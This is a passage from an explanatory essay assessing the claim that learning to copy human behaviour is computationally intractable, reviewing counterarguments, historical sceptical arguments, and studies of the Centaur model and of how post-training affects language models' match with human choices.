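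A program that matched the whole distribution of human behaviour would also perform tasks about as well as people do. Human-level performance is therefore no harder to achieve than a full match, and may be much easier. A proof that a full match is intractable would not show that human-level performance is intractable, though the reverse inference would hold.

In research mathematics, AI performance has scaled up to problems that human experts had failed to solve for decades, although van Rooij and colleagues said in 2024 that it "cannot scale up" and warned against assuming that it would simply keep improving until it reached human level. OpenAI's October release included a proof of the unique games conjecture, a central conjecture about how closely fast algorithms can approximate the solutions of hard problems. In 2022 Fortnow thought it would be a long time before AI could even fill in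 the details of one of his informal proofs. He now writes in Computational Complexity that he failed to imagine AI would be finding the proofs itself in less than five years.

These results do not refute the Ingenia Theorem. A system can find proofs without resembling a mathematician, and it does not have to learn only from records of what mathematicians do. It can also learn from a proof checker, which checks whether a proof is correct regardless of what a human would have written. No comparable checker exists for whether an apology to a friend is something a person would say. Success in mathematics also falls short of human-level performance in every domain, which is what van Rooij and colleagues mean by artificial general intelligence. But the theorem gives no reason to think that human-level performance is out of reach, in mathematics or elsewhere, so it is not evidence against forecasts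 of more capable AI.

### The argument from evolution

According to physicalism, the view that everything is physical, a physical process produced human beings. In his 2026 paper, Guerzhoy argues that anyone who thinks producing organisms with human-level language is intractable if P ≠ NP must therefore accept either that P = NP or that an exponentially unlikely event happened on Earth. The second option is not contradictory, since even if such events are extremely rare, only creatures on planets where one happened could ask about it. But Guerzhoy thinks it is clearly more reasonable to doubt that P ≠ NP, as a minority of computer scientists do. He concludes that sceptics who take P ≠ NP for granted may be begging the question.

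A rough calculation shows why the argument is attractive. Suppose there have been 10⁴⁰ cell divisions in the history of life, and each tried a different DNA sequence. That would be just enough to try every sequence of 66 letters, but the human genome has about three billion letters, so evolution cannot have produced humans by anything like exhaustive search. Natural selection keeps partial successes and builds on them, which evidently made the task much easier.

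The choice Guerzhoy offers is incomplete, however. Even if P ≠ NP, a problem can be hard in general but easy in the case that came up, as he himself argues against the 2024 proof. Evolution had to succeed only under the conditions on Earth. It is also unclear what "exponentially unlikely" means for an event that happened once, because the probability depends on n, and nobody has said what n would be for the origin of human language. Like the claim about astronomical resources, Guerzhoy's argument therefore relies on a statement about growth, which does not establish how hard or how improbable a single case is.

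Evolution also differs from Dr. Ingenia's project in that it didn't have to match a target. Any creature that survived and had offspring was good enough, whereas Dr. Ingenia has to reproduce existing human behaviour from a sample of it. The existence of people therefore shows that a physical process can produce human behaviour, but not that anyone can recover that behaviour from examples.

Defenders of the theorem can also argue that evolution doesn't remove the difficulty. Van Rooij and colleagues cite a 2020 paper by Rich, Blokpoel, de Haan and van Rooij, *How Intractability Spans the Cognitive and Evolutionary Levels of Explanation*, as an example of using complexity theory to assess claims about what could evolve. A psychologist might propose that people reason with a set of quick rules of thumb, and that evolution selected the right set. If finding such a set is itself intractable, the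 proposal still requires solving an intractable problem, through evolution instead of reasoning.

This is a good reply to anyone who treats "evolution did it" as an explanation, but it is less effective against the fact that evolution did produce people. If a model of evolution implies that human minds could not have evolved in the time available, the model most likely leaves out some structure that made the task easier. A proof that engineers cannot build a human-like system would have to show that they cannot exploit such structure.

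A child's situation resembles Dr. Ingenia's more closely than evolution's does. A child observes a limited amount of behaviour and within a few years behaves like the people around it, wherever it grows up. Given computationalism, the child's brain runs a feasible learning procedure that succeeds on a wide range of human distributions, though certainly not on Hirahara's disguised strings. Children can also ask questions and try things, advantages that the formal problem leaves out, and they inherit an inductive bias that took evolution billions of years to produce. An engineer would have to find that bias or another that works as well, and children's success does not show how long this would take.

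## Other arguments that human behaviour cannot be copied

The obstacle alleged in the Ingenia Theorem is only one of several that might prevent engineers from building a human-like program. Guerzhoy sorts sceptical arguments about language models by the alleged obstacle. Sceptics may hold that human-level language is uncomputable, intractable or unlearnable from a feasible amount of data. They may also hold that language models lack the capacity to contain a program that produces such language, or that producing it is not a computation at all.

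The same classes also apply to behaviour other than language. Guerzhoy separates the claim that human-level language *is* uncomputable or intractable, which requires a proof, from the claim that it *may be*, which is a conjecture.

### Learning a program by watching it

The difficulty of learning a program from its behaviour was familiar long before modern machine learning. Turing (1950) described a program he had set up on the Manchester computer, using only 1,000 units of storage, that answered any sixteen-figure number with another number within two seconds. He defied anyone to use its replies to predict its answer to a number they had not tried. Recording the replies would hardly help, because at one every two seconds, an observer would collect about 16 billion in a thousand years, covering only one in 630,000 of the possible inputs.

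Turing defended the idea that people might be machines. His opponents argued that people cannot be machines because no set of rules tells a person what to do in every situation, such as when a traffic light shows red and green together. Turing agreed that no such set of rules exists, but replied that people might still obey undiscovered laws of behaviour. His program shows that a long, unsuccessful search for such laws is poor evidence that there are none.

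He gave no proof that his program was hard to learn. In 1994 Kearns and Valiant proved, in *Cryptographic Limitations on Learning Boolean Formulae and Finite Automata*, that much simpler machines can be hard to learn, assuming that certain ciphers, including RSA, are secure. To use RSA, suppose Alice picks two secret primes, 3 and 11, and publishes their product, 33, together with the exponent 3. To send her the number 4, Bob calculates 4³ = 64, divides by 33 and sends the remainder, 31. Alice knows the primes, so she can work out a second exponent, 7, that reverses the process, since 31⁷ divided by 33 leaves a remainder of 4.

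Eve, an eavesdropper, knows only the published numbers, but she can make as many examples of decoding as she likes. She can encrypt 2, 4 and 5 herself, for example, and find that 8 decodes to 2, 31 to 4 and 26 to 5. She could list every case with primes this small, but with primes hundreds of digits long she would have to learn the rule, and a fast method for learning it would break the cipher. Even a fast method for guessing whether Bob's number was odd or even would break it if the guesses beat chance by a non-negligible margin, because cryptographers know how to recover the whole number from such guesses.

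The decoder can be very simple. Suppose each example also lists the results of repeatedly squaring the encrypted number, which Eve could work out anyway. Alice then only has to multiply the right entries together, and her secret is which entries to choose. For example, to compute 31⁷ she multiplies 31, 31² and 31⁴. Kearns and Valiant use this trick to show that learning short logical formulas, simplified neural networks with few layers, or finite automata from random examples is at least as hard as breaking RSA. This holds for improper learning too, so extra memory would not help.

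In the 1980s, Dana Angluin worked out how a learner can learn finite automata from examples if it can also ask questions. Suppose a lamp is on whenever the number of button presses is a multiple of three. The learner asks about one press and about two, and the lamp is off both times. Another press turns the lamp on after two presses but not after one, so the machine must have been in different states. The learner keeps looking for such differences, draws a diagram of the states and tests it on random examples. Any mismatch reveals a state missing from the diagram. The number of questions grows only polynomially with the number of states and the length of the examples.

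Turing's program could have 2¹⁰⁰⁰ states even if each of its 1,000 units of storage held a single bit, and a brain with 10¹⁴ synapses could have vastly more. Angluin's learner takes time polynomial in the number of states, so it would be useless for copying a person. It must also be able to return the machine to its starting state and try something else, but a person remembers the last question.

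The hardness results have the same limitation as the 2024 theorem, because nobody has shown that people behave like Alice's decoder. Turing evidently thought that a program could imitate human conversation. In the same paper, he estimated that such a program would need about a billion binary digits and that sixty programmers could write it in fifty years. That seemed slow to him, so he proposed building a simpler program, like a child's mind, and teaching it.

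### Limits on what a model can represent

When a sceptic claims that a language model cannot produce a particular output, Guerzhoy normally treats this as a claim about capacity. He reads "stochastic parrots", a phrase Emily Bender and colleagues coined in 2021, as such a claim because he takes it to compare language models to n-gram models. An n-gram model uses only a fixed number of preceding symbols, so it cannot add numbers of any length. For example, a model that uses the last fourteen characters must give the same output for "71234 + 50000 =" and "81234 + 50000 =", though the sums differ.

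That proof is sound for n-gram models, but it applies to language models only if they work the same way. Marvin Minsky and Seymour Papert similarly proved in 1969 that a single-layer neural network cannot compute certain functions, such as whether exactly one of two switches is on. A network with one more layer computes that function easily, and universal approximation theorems show that large enough networks can represent a very wide range of functions.

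Claims about what models cannot do are also risky when they rest on the failures of one model. In 2020 Bender and Alexander Koller observed that the language model GPT-2 could not correctly complete "Three plus five equals". They argued that no model trained purely on text could, but GPT-3, released the same year, completed it correctly.

If a network could represent the ability a sceptic says is missing, the dispute is about whether it can learn that ability. The computer scientist Yann LeCun argues that human-level language requires a model of how the world works, which language models lack. Guerzhoy interprets this as an objection about learning. Judea Pearl makes a similar argument about the ability to reason about interventions, such as closing a road. Neither argument shows that a network could not have the missing ability, so the open question is whether training on text can produce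 it. Only experiments can settle that, because no theorem establishes what information about the world is missing from text.

### Intractable to explain

A scientist who wants to explain human behaviour also has to search for something that fits the data. *How hard is cognitive science?* (Rich, de Haan and colleagues, 2021) describes an imaginary Dr. Conjectura, who has perfect records of what people do in different situations. Van Rooij co-wrote the paper, and Dr. Conjectura is clearly a forerunner of Dr. Ingenia.

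Dr. Conjectura starts with a list of observed situation-behaviour pairs, a language for writing explanations and a limit K on their length. The language reflects assumptions about how the mind works, and the length is limited because an explanation has to fit into an article or a book. The task is to find an explanation of at most K symbols that permits every observed behaviour in its situation, or to report that there is none. In one version of the problem, the explanation only has to state which behaviours each situation permits, while in the other it has to give an algorithm for producing them.

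Rich and colleagues prove the same results for both versions:

- Without a limit on length, the problem is uncomputable for some languages.
- With a limit, it is always computable, but for some languages it is intractable, even if they can express only tractable functions.
- With a limit and such a language, checking a proposed explanation is always tractable.

The uncomputability matters less than the intractability. If it is possible to check whether a description fits, Dr. Conjectura can test one after another, starting with the shortest, and will eventually find one that fits if it exists. The intractability has to rest on an assumption such as P ≠ NP, though, because if P = NP, explanations that are quick to check would also be quick to find.

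The qualification "for some languages" matters because the problem can be hard only if the language excludes trivial answers. Rich and colleagues give the example of a theory of choice in which a person assigns a value to each option and picks any option whose value reaches some minimum. If Dr. Conjectura assumes that every option reaches the minimum, the theory permits every choice anyone could make and so fits all the data. This explanation is useless, but it satisfies their formal conditions, which makes the problem trivial in this case.

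Replying to objections in an invented dialogue with Dr. Conjectura, Rich and colleagues say that the problem remains intractable even if an explanation has to fit only half of the data, and even if the system under study has few internal states and follows simple rules. So assuming one kind of mental architecture does not remove the difficulty in general. But the problem may still be tractable for the data that people actually produce, which is the gap Guerzhoy found in the 2024 proof.

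Rich and colleagues advise cognitive scientists not to look for a fixed procedure for generating explanations, and to tolerate an unbounded number of approaches. The theorem supports the first recommendation better than the second. They assume that scientists' own thinking is tractable, and they accept that a fixed number of procedures running in parallel cannot solve an intractable problem. The number of scientists is limited, so if the theorem ruled out success by a procedure, it would also rule out reliable success by the whole profession. They allow that scientists could succeed by luck. A more hopeful possibility is that the human mind is one of the easier cases of the problem.

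A copy of human behaviour doesn't have to fit into a book, and nobody has to understand it. So even if Dr. Conjectura's difficulty affects real cognitive scientists, it doesn't prove that engineers will fail to build one.

### Any belief may bear on any other

Fodor, who made the remark about flying pigs, argued that a computer would take too long to do what people do when they decide what to believe. He set out this argument most fully in *The Mind Doesn't Work That Way* (2000). It draws on the frame problem, which John McCarthy and Patrick Hayes described in 1969. If a robot moves a cup of tea from a table to a shelf, the tea moves too, but almost everything else, such as the colour of the cup and the position of the table, stays the same. The robot needs a way to update its beliefs correctly without checking every fact it has stored.

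Fodor thought that human reasoning raises the same difficulty everywhere, because anything a person knows may turn out to be relevant to anything else. News of a rail strike may explain why Anna is late, but it may also be a reason to postpone a meeting or buy milk on the way home. According to the standard computational picture of the mind, thinking consists of small steps, each of which depends only on the form of the few symbols involved. Such a mind would apparently have to search through all its beliefs to find the relevant ones, which would take far too long. People find them within seconds, so Fodor concluded that the standard picture leaves out much of how we think.

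A search can be tractable even if any belief may bear on any other. Someone with 1,000 beliefs can compare a new fact with each of them in 1,000 steps, and can compare every pair of beliefs in about 500,000. The number of steps grows exponentially only if arbitrary combinations matter, since 1,000 beliefs form about 10³⁰¹ combinations. Checking whether a large set of beliefs is consistent can be this hard, as in the satisfiability problem. A standard language model compares each word in its input with every earlier word, which takes about 50 million comparisons per layer for a text of 10,000 words. It is therefore feasible for a model to access everything in its input, although it may still fail to pick out what matters.

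Guerzhoy accepts that the frame problem is intractable in general, but he classifies Fodor's argument as a claim that human-level language *may be* intractable, because Fodor does not say that people always solve the problem exactly. They clearly don't, since someone can read about the strike at breakfast and still walk to the station. A program that copies people should sometimes make that mistake too. If the tractable cognition thesis is right, whatever people do to find relevant beliefs is feasible, and a program could do it just as fast. Fodor could avoid this conclusion by denying that the process is a computation, but then his argument would no longer depend on the general problem being intractable. His remaining point is that nobody knows how people find what is relevant, which makes such a program hard to write by hand.

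### Uncomputable minds

Landgrebe and Smith reject the assumption that a program for human behaviour exists at all. Rapaport (2023), in *Is Artificial General Intelligence Impossible?*, sets out the argument of their 2023 book, *Why Machines Will Never Rule the World*, roughly as follows:

1. The human brain is a complex system.
2. Engineers can build a machine with human-level intelligence only by emulating the brain in software, which requires a mathematical model that predicts what it will do.
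3. No mathematical model can predict a complex system in this way.
4. Therefore nobody can build such a machine.

The third premise relies on two properties of complex systems. Such a system's next behaviour may depend on its whole history, not just the last step or two, and averaging over time or space loses information about the system. Landgrebe and Smith infer that there is no distribution from which engineers could draw adequate examples of conversation. They add that even a good approximation will fail, because its errors grow exponentially.

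Rapaport objects that Landgrebe and Smith confuse two meanings of "cannot". They may have shown that no known mathematics can model the brain perfectly, but they claim that no mathematics ever could. Turing's proof that some problems are uncomputable covers every possible program, and Landgrebe and Smith offer nothing comparable. They cite the physicists Richard Feynman and Werner Heisenberg to support their claim that a mathematical revolution is out of the question. Rapaport asks whether physicists before Newton and Leibniz might have ruled out calculus in the same way. Turing's number program supports his point, since it followed simple laws that no observer could find.

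He also rejects the second premise, because a machine only has to come within the range of human abilities and need not emulate anybody's brain. For the question of copying behaviour, this reply needs some refinement, since a copy of Anna has to resemble Anna. But resembling her is still different from predicting her. Suppose a tiny error, one part in a million, doubles every minute. After twenty minutes it is as large as the quantity itself, so no model could forecast what Anna will say half an hour from now. The model might still talk just as she does. (Rapaport takes the exponential growth to suggest that the modelling problem belongs to NP, but growth in errors is a different matter from growth in computing time.)

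Turing made this distinction in 1950, in reply to the objection that the nervous system is continuous whereas a digital computer moves in discrete steps. He considered a differential analyser, a calculating machine that works with continuous quantities and so gives slightly inexact answers. A digital computer could not predict exactly what the analyser would print if asked for π, but it could choose at random among 3.12, 3.13, 3.14, 3.15 and 3.16, picking 3.14 about 55 per cent of the time. A questioner would then find it very difficult to tell the two machines apart. Even if Landgrebe and Smith are right about prediction, a program could match the probabilities of a person's answers in this way.

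Their claim that conversation has no fixed distribution is more interesting, because the definition of AI-by-Learning and most machine learning assume that there is one. People do talk differently as events and fashions change, so a program that learned from last year's conversations will gradually go out of date. The same happens to a person who spends a year at sea, and both can catch up. Change would make copying impossible only if human behaviour changed faster than any learner could follow, in which case children and newcomers could not follow it either.

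The philosopher John Lucas (1961) made the best-known argument that human thought is uncomputable, and Penrose later developed it. Kurt Gödel proved in 1931 that if a system of axioms for arithmetic is consistent and a program can list its axioms, there is a true sentence that the system cannot prove. Lucas argued that a machine can prove only what some such system can prove, whereas a human being can see that the unprovable sentence is true, so no machine is an adequate model of the mind. *Will AI Succeed?* (Rapaport, 2022) explains the usual reply, which is that Gödel's proof shows only that the sentence is true *if* the system is consistent, and another computer could work that out too. Turing had already noted that people often give wrong answers too, and that outwitting one machine does not mean outwitting all of them at once. Most logicians reject Lucas's argument. Even if it were sound,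 it would not rule out copying what people do in a limited time, because a lookup table like Block's could contain all of that behaviour.

### Behaviour, understanding and consciousness

Other objections accept that a machine might behave as people do but deny that it would be thinking. The neurosurgeon Geoffrey Jefferson said in 1949 that he would not accept that a machine equals a brain until it wrote a sonnet because of thoughts and emotions it felt. Turing replied by imagining an oral examination in which the examiner asks the machine why its sonnet compares someone to a summer's day and not a spring day. The machine answers that "a spring day" wouldn't scan, and that "a winter's day" would, but nobody wants to be compared to one. Turing thought Jefferson probably wouldn't dismiss a machine that could keep giving such answers. Even if Jefferson did dismiss it, the machine would still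 have replicated what a poet might say.

Rapaport's *Will AI Succeed?* uses colour to illustrate the separation between experience and behaviour. When Anna looks at a fire engine, she might experience the colour you experience when you look at grass. You both learned to call fire engines red and grass green, so ordinary questions about colours wouldn't reveal the difference. If experience can vary without affecting behaviour, a program can match the behaviour whatever it experiences, even if it experiences nothing. To use consciousness as an argument against replication, someone would have to identify something people do, such as describing a pain, and show that nothing could do it without being conscious.

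Bender and Koller made both kinds of claim. Besides their prediction about arithmetic, they argued that training on text alone "cannot in principle lead to learning of meaning". GPT-3 refuted the prediction, but no output could refute the claim about meaning if a system can produce all the right words without understanding them. Guerzhoy places that claim among the arguments that language is not a computation. He finds a passage by Noam Chomsky and colleagues about moral thinking harder to classify. They may mean that a language model could never produce text that looks like the result of moral thinking, which anyone can test, or that whatever it produced would not come from real moral thinking.

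Turing's challenge, the results about ciphers and automata, and the claims about capacity all concern behaviour, so they bear on whether a program could copy people. Landgrebe and Smith's argument also bears on this question as far as they deny that any model could produce the behaviour, and Lucas's does as far as he thinks people can give answers that no machine could. Fodor's argument does if it means that a machine could not find relevant beliefs in time, but not if it means only that people find them in some other way. Jefferson's demand for feelings and Bender and Koller's claim about meaning do not bear on whether a perfect copy is possible.

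## How closely current models reproduce human behaviour

Van Rooij and colleagues also claim that existing AI systems fail even the theorem's low bar, which requires a system to produce possible human behaviour only slightly more often than chance. Researchers can test this claim whether or not the theorem applies to people. In an article from Radboud University, van Rooij says that training can at best produce a "decoy", a system that looks impressive and may trick people into thinking it can act like a human. Van Rooij and Guest expect careful tests, and even common-sense questions, to expose such decoys.

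No test of an existing system could refute the theorem itself, because the theorem is about what happens as n, the length of a situation, grows. A test measures a program's margin over chance at only one length or a few. Suppose a model beats chance by 20 percentage points in situations of 100,000 bits. That result is consistent with the margin staying the same for longer situations, but also with it halving for every further 1,000 bits, which would leave a margin of about 10⁻³¹ at 200,000 bits. A model's failure on a test would not confirm the theorem either, because another method might succeed.

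The claim about existing systems does not have this problem, because it concerns only the lengths that these systems actually handle.

### Centaur

Centaur is a language model that predicts what people do in psychological experiments. Binz, Akata and colleagues built it using Psych-101, a dataset covering 160 experiments, 60,092 participants and 10,681,650 choices (*A foundation model to predict and capture human cognition*, 2025). They wrote out each participant's session as text, including the instructions, what the participant saw and every choice. In many of the experiments, people choose repeatedly between slot machines with unknown payouts, so a line of the transcript might record that the participant pressed L and got 84 points.

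The team started with Llama 3.1 70B, a language model with 70 billion adjustable numbers, or parameters, which Meta had already trained on ordinary text. They left these parameters unchanged and added 0.15 per cent more. They then trained the new parameters to predict only the participants' responses, not the rest of each transcript. This took about five days on a single graphics processor, far less computing power than Meta's original training.

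The team trained Centaur on data from 90 per cent of the participants and tested it on the rest. Before each choice, the model assigns a probability to every option. Its score is the negative logarithm of the probability it assigned to the option the person chose, so lower is better. A probability of 80 per cent scores 0.22, and one of 20 per cent scores 1.61. With two options, blind guessing scores 0.69.

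Binz and colleagues compared Centaur with Llama and with cognitive models, which are formulas that psychologists design for particular kinds of task. The Rescorla–Wagner model, for example, keeps an estimate V of what each slot machine is worth and changes it after every reward r by

V ← V + α(r − V).

If α is 0.5 and V is 0.5, a reward of 1 raises V to 0.75. The model is then more likely to choose the machine with the higher estimate. With a typical setting for the strength of this preference, it would choose a machine estimated at 0.75 over one estimated at 0.5 about 65 per cent of the time.

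| Test | Centaur | Llama | Cognitive models |
|---|---|---|---|
| New participants in known experiments | 0.44 | 0.58 | 0.56 |
| Known task with a new story | 0.51 | 0.63 | 0.61 |
| Three slot machines instead of two | 0.42 | 0.62 | 0.98 |
| Logical reasoning | 1.65 | 1.92 | none available |

For new participants, these scores mean that Centaur gave the actual choice a probability of about 64 per cent (as a geometric mean), compared with 56 per cent for Llama and 57 per cent for the cognitive models. Centaur beat the cognitive models in all but one of the experiments for which the team had such a model. But the comparison was somewhat unfair to the cognitive models. As Namazova, Brondetta and colleagues (2025) point out in *Not Yet AlphaFold for the Mind*, Binz and colleagues fitted one set of parameters to all the participants, whereas psychologists usually fit such a model to each person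 separately.

The remaining rows of the table cover experiments that were not in the training data. In the task with a new story, participants originally chose between spaceships that usually flew to different planets. The new version replaced the spaceships with magic carpets, and Centaur predicted people's choices in it much better than Llama did. Centaur also handled a task with three slot machines, although its training data included tasks with two machines and with more than three. The cognitive model for the two-machine task did little better on the three-machine version than random guessing, which scores 1.10 with three options. Centaur also predicted people's answers better than Llama did in logical reasoning, which Binz and colleagues had deliberately kept out of the training data.

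Centaur's developers also let it play on its own, feeding its choices back into the transcript. In the horizon task, where people choose between two slot machines and know how many choices remain, it earned 54.1 points on average, compared with 52.8 for people. In the spaceship task, it also reproduced differences between people. Suppose a spaceship happens to fly to a planet it rarely visits, and the participant finds treasure there. Some people choose the same spaceship again because it led to treasure, while others choose the one that usually goes to that planet. Centaur's simulated participants included both kinds, and some that mixed the two strategies.

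In a further test, Centaur predicted the moves of either people or an artificial player in economic games. It was right 64 per cent of the time for people but only 35 per cent for the artificial player, which human participants had also found harder to predict. Russ Poldrack, a cognitive scientist at Stanford University who was not involved in the work, told The New York Times (2025) that Centaur was the first model that could do all these types of task just as a human subject does.

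### Centaur and the low bar

Comparing these results with the theorem's low bar requires deciding which responses count as human. People choose each slot machine at some point, so both keys belong to B_s, the set of behaviours that people may show. If the two keys are also the only possible behaviours, every response counts as human, and the definition excludes that case.

Suppose instead that the possible behaviours are all of the roughly 128,000 tokens (pieces of text) that Llama can print. A random guess is then right once in 64,000 attempts, while a model that always prints one of the two keys is right every time. On this reading Centaur and Llama both clear the bar easily, as would a program that pressed J on every trial.

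Playing slot machines is a tiny part of life, but a model needs to do well in only one easy part to beat chance by the required margin. If written tasks make up one situation in 1,000, and a model behaves as a person might in half of them, its overall margin over chance is about one in 2,000, even if it only guesses in all other situations. An average transcript in Psych-101 has about 4,200 tokens, or roughly 135,000 bits. If the required margin is 1/n, where n is the length in bits, the model would have to beat chance by only one in 135,000.

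The claim that existing systems fail the low bar is therefore wrong if taken literally. Van Rooij and colleagues could set a higher bar and their theorem would still hold, but they would have to specify how close a match they require, and they could no longer say that existing systems fail even an extremely easy test.

Centaur passes at least the simplest version of a stricter test. When people chose among three slot machines, it assigned their actual choices a probability of about 66 per cent, twice what guessing would give. This result fits van Rooij and Guest's concession about well-circumscribed tasks, but it is little evidence of whether the same model could take part in a family argument.

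### Memory, reaction times and missing instructions

Federico Adolfi, who co-wrote the 2024 paper with van Rooij, predicted that stringent tests would show that Centaur is "very easy to break". He also called 160 experiments "a grain of sand in the infinite pool of cognition", according to Science's *Researchers claim their AI model simulates the human mind* (2025).

The psychologist Jeffrey Bowers of the University of Bristol and his colleagues found that Centaur could recall up to 256 digits in a short-term memory test, whereas people can usually remember about seven. In a reaction-time test, they could get it to respond in one millisecond. Bowers concluded that nobody can trust the model beyond its training data. In *Centaur: A model without a theory*, he and his colleagues trace such results to its lack of basic human limits. A person who hears a list of digits has to keep them in mind,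 but Centaur has the whole list in its input and only needs to copy it.

These are failures even under van Rooij and colleagues' lenient definition. A few trained memory athletes can recall 256 digits, but nobody can see a signal and press a key within a millisecond, because nerves and muscles are too slow. So the prediction that strict tests would reveal Centaur's failures was right. Centaur could still pass the low bar, which depends on the average over all situations rather than on those where a tester expects it to fail.

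Centaur did not produce realistic reaction times when Bowers's team asked for them, but its probabilities did contain information about human timing. In the original study, Binz and colleagues used Centaur's uncertainty about each choice to predict how long people took to make it, and this worked better than using the cognitive models' uncertainty.

Other critics asked whether Centaur uses information about the task at all. Some participants tend to repeat their last choice and others to alternate, and a model can use these patterns to predict choices without that information. In *Centaur May Have Learned a Shortcut that Explains Away Psychological Tasks*, Xie and Zhu report that Centaur still beats cognitive models when the text describes no psychological task. In some other tasks, it does worse than those models when the history of choices is missing.

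Liu and Ding (2025), in *Can Centaur truly simulate human cognition?*, altered the text of the four tasks on which Centaur had done best. In one of these tasks, participants see trees with different numbers of leaves and branches and learn which kinds grow well in each of two gardens. Liu and Ding removed the instructions, removed everything except the participant's key presses, or replaced the instructions with an order to answer J every time. They scored Centaur's predictions against what the participants had done in the original tasks.

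Centaur still beat the cognitive models on all four tasks when the instructions were missing or replaced, and on two when only the key presses were left. Liu and Ding conclude that it relies on superficial statistical cues and does not truly understand instructions. But they found that it predicted significantly better with the original text in every comparison, so it does use some information about the task.

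The test with only key presses is strong evidence that much of Centaur's advantage comes from patterns in people's choices. The test with the order to answer J is harder to interpret, because the rest of the transcript shows a participant who presses both keys despite the order. Centaur's training rewards predicting that such a participant will keep disobeying, so its failure to answer J does not show that it cannot understand the instruction.

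Live Science's *Can AI really simulate human thinking?* reports that Centaur's authors did not respond to questions about Liu and Ding's study before the article appeared. Chris Burr of the Alan Turing Institute told Live Science that the study shifts the burden of proof. He said it does not refute the broader research programme, because it covers only four tasks and Centaur still performs best when given the full text.

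Later work by Binz and his colleagues bears on the objection. They reported in May 2026 that, on a set of new tasks outside its training data, Centaur predicted people's behaviour better than the model it came from, so it probably had not just memorised the quirks of particular experiments. But some habits, such as repeating the last choice, are common to many tasks, so the improvement does not show how much Centaur relies on understanding each task.

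### Predicting one choice and producing many

A model can predict each of a person's choices well and still behave quite unlike that person when it acts alone. Suppose someone plays a slot machine 55 times, notices that it has stopped paying, and switches to another for 45 plays. After the first play, a model that always predicts a repeat of the person's last choice is wrong only once, but if it plays by itself, it never switches machines.

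Namazova and colleagues tested Centaur for this weakness. In one task, the better of two slot machines became the worse one halfway through. Centaur predicted the choices in their data better than Llama did, but when it played alone it adapted less clearly to the change, and in some runs it never switched machines. Llama's own play looked more like the normal pattern. The comparison data for this task came from a Rescorla–Wagner model, not people, which makes the result somewhat less direct, although people and animals are known to switch after a few trials.

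Namazova and colleagues used human data for the horizon task. People explore more when they have six choices left than when they have one, because they can use what they learn in later choices. Centaur did not reproduce this effect or people's improvement over the six choices. Binz and colleagues had reported a good match in the same task, but they compared total points and a statistical estimate of exploration. Namazova and colleagues looked at how often the better slot machine was chosen at each step. Because two players can earn the same total in different ways, the difference in measures explains part of the disagreement, but not why only one team found human-like exploration.

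Centaur did worst on the Wisconsin Card Sorting Test, which was not in its training data. Participants sort cards by colour, shape or number without being told which rule applies, and the rule changes without warning. Centaur stuck to old rules and lost track of correct ones much more often than people did. A cognitive model designed for the test did better at predicting people's choices and at taking the test on its own.

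These results matter for replication because a copy of a person has to act without that person there to correct it, and its odd choices then affect what happens next, as an odd remark does in a conversation.

It is also unclear how much Centaur's special training contributes to its match with human behaviour. In *Taming the Centaur(s) with LAPITHS*, Da Pelo, Donvito and colleagues (2026) gave other language models a description of the spaceship task without training them on it. Some of these models matched people's choices about as well as Centaur did.

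Orr, Cranford and colleagues (2026), in *Zenon's Demon and the Denial of Domain-Generality for Transformer-Based Computational Models*, argue that Centaur has only ever done one task. In each experiment it reads the beginning of a story about a participant and continues it, so for Centaur the two tasks in each of the 12,720 possible pairs of experiments are identical. This is an objection to treating Centaur as a general theory of the mind, and it matters less for copying behaviour, where only the responses count. But Orr and colleagues add that the method works only for behaviour that can be captured in text, which leaves out how a person walks, draws or hesitates before answering.

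### How training an assistant changes the match

Companies build assistants such as ChatGPT in two stages. They first train a base model to predict text. They then train it further, in a stage called post-training, to follow requests, reason correctly or handle images. *Post-training makes large language models less human-like* (Binz, Akata and colleagues, 2026) examined how post-training changes models' match with human behaviour. Its new dataset, Psych-201, contains 25.9 million responses from 208,021 participants, about three and a half times as many people as Psych-101.

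They compared base models with their post-trained versions in three openly available model families, Qwen, Llama and Olmo. The base model predicted human behaviour better in almost every comparison. They measured the difference with Cohen's d, which is the gap between two averages divided by the typical spread of the individual values. The average d was 0.11 for models trained to follow instructions, 0.14 for reasoning models and 0.07 for models that also process images.

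The effect is very consistent but modest. A d of 0.14 is below even 0.2, which is conventionally considered small. If the scores followed a bell curve, it would mean that a randomly chosen prediction from the reasoning model was worse than one from the base model about 54 times in 100. The effect is larger in newer models. For models trained to follow instructions, the average d in successive generations of Qwen was 0.02, 0.04, 0.13 and 0.16. The base models themselves matched people better with each generation.

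An experiment in Psych-201 suggests why. Participants see strings such as "bloodshed" and "bunkpunk" and press one of two keys to indicate whether each is a real word. One participant correctly rejected "bunkpunk" but also rejected the real word "seaplane". A good model of people has to allow for such mistakes, but a model that has learned to give correct answers will assign them a low probability. The gap between base and post-trained models was indeed largest in experiments on language and reasoning.

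Binz and colleagues counted how often each model's most probable answer was the one the person gave, and the post-trained models did worse on this measure too. They tend to give less varied answers, but greater confidence alone would not change this count, so overconfidence does not fully explain their worse results.

Shapira, Tennenholtz and Reichart (2026), in *Alignment Makes Language Models Normative, Not Descriptive*, found a much larger difference between base and post-trained models in games where people bargain, negotiate, decide whether to trust a seller or choose whether to cooperate. They tested 120 pairs of models on 10,050 human decisions in games with several rounds. After excluding pairs that gave unusable predictions, they found that the base model's probabilities correlated more closely with people's decisions in 213 comparisons, and the post-trained model's in 22.

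The result was the opposite when there was no history to respond to. Post-trained models won 57 to 14 in single-round games and 62 to 28 when people chose between two lotteries. They were also ahead in the opening round of the longer games. In bargaining, for example, they led 61 to 32 in the first round but lost 82 to 4 from the second round on.

Shapira and colleagues explain this by the difference between normative behaviour, which people approve of or theory recommends, and descriptive behaviour, which is what people do. Post-training rewards answers that human raters like. In a standard form of post-training, the optimal model multiplies each answer's original probability by a factor proportional to e^(r/β), where r is the reward and β determines how far the model may move from the base model. Suppose people retaliate against an unfair partner half of the time, and the base model predicts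 this correctly. If the reward multiplies the odds of forgiveness by nine, the model predicts forgiveness 90 per cent of the time, and its average log loss worsens from 0.69 to 1.20. In a single-round game, where people's choices are closer to what game theory recommends, a similar shift can improve the predictions.

This explanation fits the reversal better than the idea that post-training simply damages a model, since damage should show up everywhere. But it also has to account for the Psych-201 results, where post-training reduced the match in every domain, including risky choices. One possible reason for the difference is that most Psych-201 transcripts contain long histories of earlier choices, where base models do best. The studies also used different measures, and correlation can be unaffected by errors that the negative logarithm penalises, such as predicting 90 per cent whenever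 the true figure is 60.

Both studies are limited as evidence about AI in general. Companies do not release base models for most of their strongest systems, so outside researchers cannot make the comparison for those systems. The people in Shapira and colleagues' games also played against language models, although none knew this for certain. Centaur is a post-trained model, yet it predicts people better than its base model does, with an average d of 0.28 on new tasks. Post-training can therefore increase the match with human behaviour when it aims at human answers, although it reduces the match when it aims at helpful or correct ones.

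### Copies of particular people

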